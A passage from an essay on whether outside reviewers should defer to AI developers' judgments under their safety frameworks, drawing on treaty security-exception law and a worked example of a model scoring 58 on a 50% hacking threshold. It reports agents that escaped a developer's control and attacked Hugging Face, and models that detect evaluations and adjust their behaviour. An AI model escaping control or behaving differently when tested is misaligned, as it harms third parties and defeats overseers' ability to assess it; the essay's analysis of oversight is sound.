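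The study suggests that companies act on many promises even when no judge can enforce them, but it also shows that outsiders can find out little about the rest. Fear for its reputation will not restrain a company much if nobody can tell whether it kept its word.

### Whether outsiders can identify abuse

The Saudi case is the best evidence that a reviewer can catch abuse without making the decision itself. The panel accepted Saudi Arabia's policy of ending contact with Qatar and found only that the country's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster was unrelated to that policy.

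METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research shows that a reviewer can also assess a developer's reasoning separately from its conclusion. METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR went beyond the good-faith test by giving its own view of the risk, but its criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning did not depend on that view.

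Judgments close to a threshold are much harder to review. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research requires a doubling of the rate of progress, and METR's main estimate in November was 1.9. But Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR's team was not unanimous. Early that month, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's public report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. The evidence was uncertain enough that both positions could be honest.

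In a case like this, a reviewer cannot infer bad faith from the company's answer, but can check whether the company recorded the evidence against its view and whether it treated doubt the same way when doubt was inconvenient. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex raises the second question, because the company assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability but not about its autonomy.

Even a careful reviewer would miss some errors. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem. A developer could therefore honestly report a low score, keep perfect records and still be wrong. Good-faith review would rightly clear that developer, because it acted in good faith. But the public also wants protection from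 dangerous models, and good-faith review protects it only from dishonest companies.

### Whether developers deserve the same deference

When a state accepts the words "which it considers" in a treaty, it gives every other party the same freedom to judge for itself. In 1947, some American negotiators opposed unlimited discretion because they expected foreign governments to abuse it. A developer writes its framework alone, so it has no such reason to fear loose wording. Schill and Briese's main defence of self-judging clauses is that the other parties read and agreed to them, but the public never agreed to a developer's framework. The US government was a party to the White House commitments but set up no way to monitor them. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and that rule would suit safety frameworks better than deference does.

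States can also retaliate against a government that stretches a security exception, for example with tariffs, which makes lenient review less dangerous. Customers can leave an AI developer, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have been its customers. Hugging Face had no part in designing the OpenAI test that led to the break-in. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

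Governments claim deference on security because they are responsible for protecting their populations. Developers claim it on the ground that they understand their models better than anyone else. They often do, and a reviewer should take that seriously on technical questions, but outside experts can learn much of what developers know. British and American government testers, for example, have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

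Technical knowledge also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that a developer selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient, and so decides for society which risks are tolerable. An engineer may know best how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but that gives the engineer no special authority over how much of that risk other people should accept.

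Confidentiality is a better reason to close the proceedings than to make the review lenient. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under agreed terms. A state may have secrets it cannot show to any foreign judge, but a developer can usually find a reviewer who is neither a competitor nor a security risk.

Developers can also change their commitments far more easily than states can change a treaty. Zhu found nine instances in which a developer changed a document's text at the same web address or under the same version label without marking it as a new version. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier texts of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers cannot check its published list of changes against them. A reviewer might struggle even to establish which rule applied on a given day.

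Developers can also amend their own rules easily, which removes one of the best reasons for lenience. States need flexible exceptions partly because they cannot rewrite a 1947 treaty whenever circumstances change. A developer that discovers a bad rule can announce a better one before it acts, so it has less need for a generous reading of the old one.

Finally, a state has to invoke an exception to escape a duty, whereas a developer's own finding often decides whether a duty arises at all. Regular reports partly make up for this. In its August report, quoted by SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said that its threshold had not been met but that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Once a company publishes such a statement, a reviewer can ask what supports it.

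The case for deference is much weaker for developers than for states. Developers' technical knowledge justifies some leeway in interpreting uncertain test results, but not in judging whether they ran the promised tests or followed their own procedures.

### How strict the review should be

Honest people disagree even on technical questions. In the White House study, two researchers independently scored the same companies on the same indicators and disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, partly because the commitments were vague. If researchers with no stake in the result disagree on almost a quarter of the scores, a developer may read its promise differently from its critics without acting in bad faith.

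The science also changes quickly, so a strict reviewer might hold a developer to a test that researchers no longer trust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports a related concern from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards.

Lenient review relies on the honesty of a company that profits from one of the possible answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their assessments or approve a model early to meet a release date. It also warns of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. The company could then reach the convenient answer without anyone lying.

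The company also holds most of the evidence. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of its agents' escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Anyone reviewing the company's good faith would need to know which it was, because ignoring a sign is less likely to be an honest mistake than missing one. The best evidence of that is in OpenAI's own records.

These considerations favour strict review of procedure and lenient review of scientific judgment. A reviewer should accept a debatable conclusion if the developer ran the tests it promised, kept the results and addressed the unfavourable ones. If the developer did not do this work or will not show it, that should count against it, as missing evidence counted against Japan in the whaling case. This standard is close to Schill and Briese's version of good faith, but it puts a heavier burden on the party that holds the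 evidence.

One part of the WTO test should be reversed for AI developers. The panel in Russia's case required less explanation the closer a situation was to war, because a government then has an obvious interest in defending itself. A developer should have to explain more as a model approaches a dangerous threshold, because a mistake could then do the public the most harm and the company may have the most to lose by judging accurately.

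The strongest objection to strict review is that it discourages developers from making promises. The separate compliance documents that followed SB 53 suggest this. It would be better for the law to require a minimum set of precise commitments and enforce those strictly. For more ambitious voluntary goals, a duty to report progress honestly may be enough.

### A limit of 50 and a score of 58

Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards before release if it determines that a model can complete more than 50% of a certain class of hacking tasks. It tests a model on 100 such tasks, and the model completes 58. The developer says the excess is within measurement error and releases the model without the safeguards.

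If the tasks are a random sample and the results are independent, the usual 95% range for the model's true success rate is

58% ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 48% to 68%

The developer is right that the test does not rule out a true rate of 50% or less. But the true rate could also be higher than 58%, which is still the best estimate. If the true rate were exactly 50%, the model would score 58 or more only about 7% of the time.

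With no review, the developer's explanation is final. Critics can object, but the release stands.

Because the framework uses the words "if it determines", a reviewer applying the good-faith test would ask whether the developer honestly relied on measurement error and whether that reason was plausible. The error is real and large enough to matter, so the developer would probably win. If the wording had instead been "a model that scores above 50", the score would be an objective condition and the developer would lose at once.

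The company would probably lose if it had declared an earlier model safe at 45% without mentioning measurement error. The same calculation gives that model a range of about 35% to 55%, so it too might have been over the limit. A company that cites measurement error only when a score is too high is probably using it as an excuse.

Under reasonableness review, the developer would lose on the score of 58 alone. The limit is supposed to keep developers from releasing dangerous models without safeguards, and the best evidence put this model over the limit. The developer could have reduced the uncertainty by running 200 more tasks. If the success rate had stayed at 58%, the range would have narrowed to about 52% to 64%, which excludes 50%. If the model had completed only 89 of the new tasks, its total would have been 147 out of 300, or 49%, and the developer would probably have won.

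In a full review, the reviewer decides afresh whether the model exceeds the limit. A reviewer with only the score of 58 would conclude that it does, but one that ran its own tests might find that the model had memorised some of the tasks during training and was much less capable than the score suggested. The release would then have been correct, though for a reason the developer never gave, so a full review can clear a dishonest developer.

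| Standard | Score of 58, developer cites error | Developer had also ignored error when an earlier model scored 45 | Instead, 200 more tasks bring the total to 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Release stands | Release stands | Release stands |
| Good-faith review | Developer probably wins | Developer probably loses | Developer wins |
| Reasonableness review | Developer loses | Developer loses | Developer probably wins |
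| Full review | Developer loses, unless new tests show otherwise | Developer loses, unless new tests show otherwise | Depends on the reviewer's own assessment |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a developer to change or sidestep its threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that falls below a threshold. But he would like them to honour thresholds even when they think a result should not count.

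The developer in the example could have avoided the dispute by saying in advance how it would treat error. If its rule had required the whole 95% range to be below 50%, a model could have completed at most 40 of the 100 tasks and still met the requirement. An imprecise test would then count against the developer, which would have a reason to build a better one.

### Who could judge

Courts are best equipped to test honesty, because they can order a company to hand over internal messages and its staff to testify under oath. But they usually act after the harm is done. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the case may take years. A regulator such as the European Commission can act sooner and run its own tests on a model, if it can hire people with the necessary skills.

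Brundage and colleagues propose a third kind of reviewer, independent auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors could interview staff and read records of internal decisions, such as OpenAI's reasons for concluding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The public might see a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, might receive the full version.

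The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say the top two are not yet feasible. This limits good-faith review, because auditors cannot yet rule out the deception it is meant to catch. For now, they are better suited to checking whether a developer recorded its reasons and whether the evidence supports them.

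An auditor's independence depends heavily on the terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, under such terms, readers who see only published reviews cannot know whether a company has blocked others.

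METR had better terms for its November assessment of Anthropic's research. It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and would standardise the terms of their work, so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a separate body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of the group work at METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models and might gain work from the proposal. This potential conflict of interest makes the separate body more important, but it is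 not a reason to deny auditors access.

An auditor can establish what a developer did but cannot punish the developer. Rost uses a definition of accountability under which a party must also justify its conduct to a competent body that can impose consequences. A workable system could have auditors examine the evidence and a regulator or court decide the consequences.

### Minimum conditions

The good-faith test could work for AI developers if at least these conditions held:

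1. The reviewer applies the version of the framework that was in force when the developer began testing the model. Otherwise, the developer in the example could raise its limit to 60 after seeing the score.
2. The developer records a decision on each threshold before release and at regular intervals for models it uses internally. This includes decisions that a model is below a threshold.
3. The developer writes down its reasons before it acts, including the evidence against its decision.
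4. The reviewer sees the underlying evidence, and the developer cannot dismiss the reviewer or veto the findings.
5. If the developer withholds relevant evidence from the reviewer without a good reason, the reviewer may assume that it is unfavourable.
6. A regulator or court can order a remedy or impose a penalty.

California's law meets the last condition for the frameworks it covers, but it does not require an outside reviewer to see the evidence before release. The European Union comes closer, but its code of practice lets developers change their own thresholds after seeing test results.
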